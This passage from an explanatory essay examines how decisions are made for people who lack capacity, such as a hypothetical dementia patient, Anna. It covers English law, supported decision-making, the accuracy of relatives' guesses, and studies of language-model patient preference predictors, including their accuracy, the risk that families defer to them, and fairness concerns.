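They must also involve Anna as far as they can and, where practicable, consult her carers and others interested in her welfare. The Act does not rank past wishes above present ones, and it adopts neither Dworkin's view nor Dresser's. It also does not make medical benefit decisive. In a 2015 case, a 73-year-old man with a severe mental illness did not want surgeons to amputate his infected leg, although he would probably die without the operation. The judge found that he lacked capacity but ruled that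 forcing the operation on him was not in his best interests.

Refusals of treatment are an exception, where the law comes closer to Dworkin's view. If an adult with capacity refuses a specific treatment in advance, the refusal binds doctors as long as it is valid and covers the situation. For life-sustaining treatment, it must be in writing, signed and witnessed. Margo's document could therefore bind an English hospital, unless she had since done something clearly inconsistent with it. It is debatable whether enjoying life with dementia counts. Anna can't make a binding refusal of ham, because a meal is not a medical treatment. If she had written "never give me meat", her carers would have to consider it but could still decide against it.

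The Act is an awkward model for a reward function because it lists what people should consider but leaves them to decide how to weigh each factor in each case. A robot could still do much of the preparation for these decisions by keeping Anna's written statements, recording how she reacts this week and showing both to the nurse.

### Supported decision-making

The main rival model keeps the decision with Anna. Under Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and should get the support they need to use it. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention told governments to replace decisions made for people in their "best interests" with supported decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, others should act on the best interpretation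 of that person's will and preferences.

At lunch, a supporter might hold up both plates, name what is on them in a few words and wait, or come back after Anna's nap when she is more alert. English law also requires such help, but if the help fails, it lets someone else decide for her. A care robot could be good at this, because it doesn't get impatient and can play Anna a recording of what she said about the garden in April. But its influence would be hard to see, because whoever chooses the order of the plates and the moment for the recording can steer a confused person without lying.

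The philosophers' dispute also arises in supported decision-making. Anna's will may be never to eat animals, while her preference at lunch is ham. Her supporter would still have to decide which to help her act on.

### How well relatives guess

For people who once had capacity, American law mostly uses a different standard, substituted judgment, under which a stand-in such as a spouse or child should make the decision the patient would have made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view is to follow an advance directive if there is one, otherwise to use substituted judgment, and to fall back on best interests only when too little is known about the patient. Most people leave no directive, so many decisions depend on how well relatives guess what the patient would have chosen.

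Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as resuscitation in imagined situations, and their stand-ins separately predicted their answers. The studies covered 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and stand-ins, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers. The stand-ins predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Stand-ins chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and several studies found that doctors did worse than stand-ins.

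*I Wish I Knew*, an article on older couples, describes research in which discussing wishes beforehand didn't make stand-ins more accurate either. It only made them less likely to say they didn't know. After a long talk, Anna's daughter might therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the situations the rule could handle, it did as well as the stand-ins, predicting correctly in 78.5% of cases compared with their 78.4%. Both figures are above 68% because these situations were easier.

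### From statistics to a model of one person

Encouraged by that result, ethicists proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would estimate a person's wishes from surveys of similar people. In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) list traits that correlate with treatment preferences, including age, gender, ethnicity, education and religion. Critics objected that such a program could be right about Anna without using her own reasons. From the fact that most 84-year-old women in her town would refuse a feeding tube, it might correctly predict that she would too, but that fact wouldn't be her reason for refusing.

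Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, answer with a model trained on the individual. They start from an ordinary large language model, which has learned to predict text from a huge collection of other people's writing. Fine-tuning then continues the training on text by or about one person, which adjusts part of the network so that its answers come to resemble hers. For Anna the material could include:

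- e-mails, letters and posts
- medical records and, with her permission, transcripts of talks with her doctor
- answers to questions about treatments she might one day need
- choices in a game that makes her trade one good against another, such as a longer life against less pain
- what her daughter and friends say she would want

Developers can train the model more times on the medical material than on Anna's shopping history, so that the medical material counts for more. Doctors or relatives would then describe the situation to the model and ask what Anna would choose. The model should also predict how sure she would be and how she would want others to decide, for instance whether her daughter's opinion should count for more than her own old wishes. It could cite evidence, such as an e-mail from 1990 about a friend's father who could no longer speak after a stroke.

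In a follow-up, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) clarify that the aim is treatment that fits the patient's deeper values. If a patient had always refused drips out of a terror of needles, the model should not predict another refusal. This aim is close to a considered preference, but it is harder to check, since people can report what they would choose more easily than what their deeper values imply.

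### What the tests found

Nobody had finished and formally tested a predictor of this kind when Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026, but three experiments come close. In one, researchers used Swiss survey data to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped (summarised in TUM's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, 2025). Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and had it predict the rest (*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*). Sim, Quek and colleagues had people train an agent based on GPT-4o to decide about resuscitation for them (*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 2025).

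| Source | Whose wishes | Who or what predicted them | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues | 2,595 patients, each with a stand-in | Relatives and other stand-ins | 68% |
| TUM | 1,811 Swiss survey participants | Statistical models | Up to 70.6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 50 synthetic patients, based on real choices | GPT-4 | 70.5% |
| Sim and colleagues | 15 adults aged 41 to 68 | GPT-4o | 75% |

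The rows cover different questions, so the small differences between them mean little. The Swiss study is the largest and the only one of the three that compared its models with partners' predictions for the same people. All its models predicted better than the partners, including one that used only demographic data. This is encouraging for prediction but doesn't prove that personal writings are necessary. Cheng and colleagues compare GPT-4 with carers who do no better than chance. GPT-4's lead almost disappears when it is compared with the 68% in the review.

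Sim and colleagues report a higher figure, 86.7%, for the share of 75 decisions in which participants said they agreed with the agent after reading its reasoning. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* repeats this figure in presenting a predictor now under development in Singapore. Before reading the reasoning, however, participants had written down their own choices, and the agent matched only 56 of them, or 75%. A rule that ignored the person and said yes to resuscitation in the two situations with the better outlook and no in the other three would have matched 53. That rule was chosen with hindsight, but its result suggests that the agent had learned little about individuals.

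Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study in which language models imitated 1,052 people, using two-hour interviews about their lives. The models reproduced people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later. This score is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeat 80% of their answers, such a model gets 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% right.

A language model may not be the best tool for predicting a person's wishes. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of one person's judgements about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other judgements, whereas a small neural network fitted to the same 20 reached 82% accuracy. The language models were not fine-tuned on the examples, so the fine-tuning that Earp and colleagues propose might do better.

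### False authority, thin data and the person's own say

Critics worry that families will find it hard to reject a numerical prediction. Sim and colleagues' results support this worry: participants switched to the agent's answer in 9 of the 19 decisions where it contradicted them. They may have learned something from its reasons, or they may have deferred to it. The participants were healthy adults deciding about themselves, and a frightened daughter deciding about her mother would probably find it harder to resist. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use the predictor, and that humans would remain responsible for the decision.

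A family would also need to know how little one prediction adds. Suppose a model is right 70.6% of the time, Anna's daughter is right 68% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.706 × 0.68 / (0.706 × 0.68 + 0.294 × 0.32) ≈ 84%

When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

0.706 × 0.32 / (0.706 × 0.32 + 0.294 × 0.68) ≈ 53%

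The model could thus reassure a daughter who already leans the same way, but it could hardly settle a quarrel.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects that the model may have too little relevant data. If Anna wrote clearly about feeding tubes, her family can read what she wrote, and if she didn't, the model has to guess from e-mails about unrelated subjects. The model may still help in cases between these, by finding a pattern in hundreds of remarks that no relative would ever collect. But where there is too little evidence, a language model may fall back on what is common in its original training data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, so a model that drifts towards the majority view would misjudge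 some groups more than others. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical fault that better fine-tuning could correct, and they want someone to build the predictor and find out.

The most relevant objection for a care robot concerns the person's own say. Earp and colleagues want to know what the patient valued when she was last able to decide, which puts them on Dworkin's side. That is reasonable for someone in a coma, who has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones, but Anna does have present wishes at lunch. Earp and colleagues allow that a patient's current attitudes may deserve weight in their own right, but the prediction doesn't include that weight, so somebody has to add it. A robot that consulted only the model would take Anna's ham away because of her earlier values, even though she no longer minds eating it.

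According to *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), no clinic had adopted a preference predictor eighteen years after one was first proposed. Funer and Hempeler would rather see more investment in digital tools that help people state their wishes while they can. Earp and colleagues point out that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write directives, and that a recent review found no evidence that planning ahead changes the care people get. They also mention a suggestion that would partly satisfy both sides, which is to have the predictor draft a directive for the person to correct while she still has capacity.

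For Anna that would mean using the model in April. It could predict that she would give up the garden to avoid a fall, and she could correct it. So that she doesn't simply agree with the prediction, someone should ask for her own answer first, as Sim and colleagues did, and keep that answer even if she changes her mind after reading the model's.
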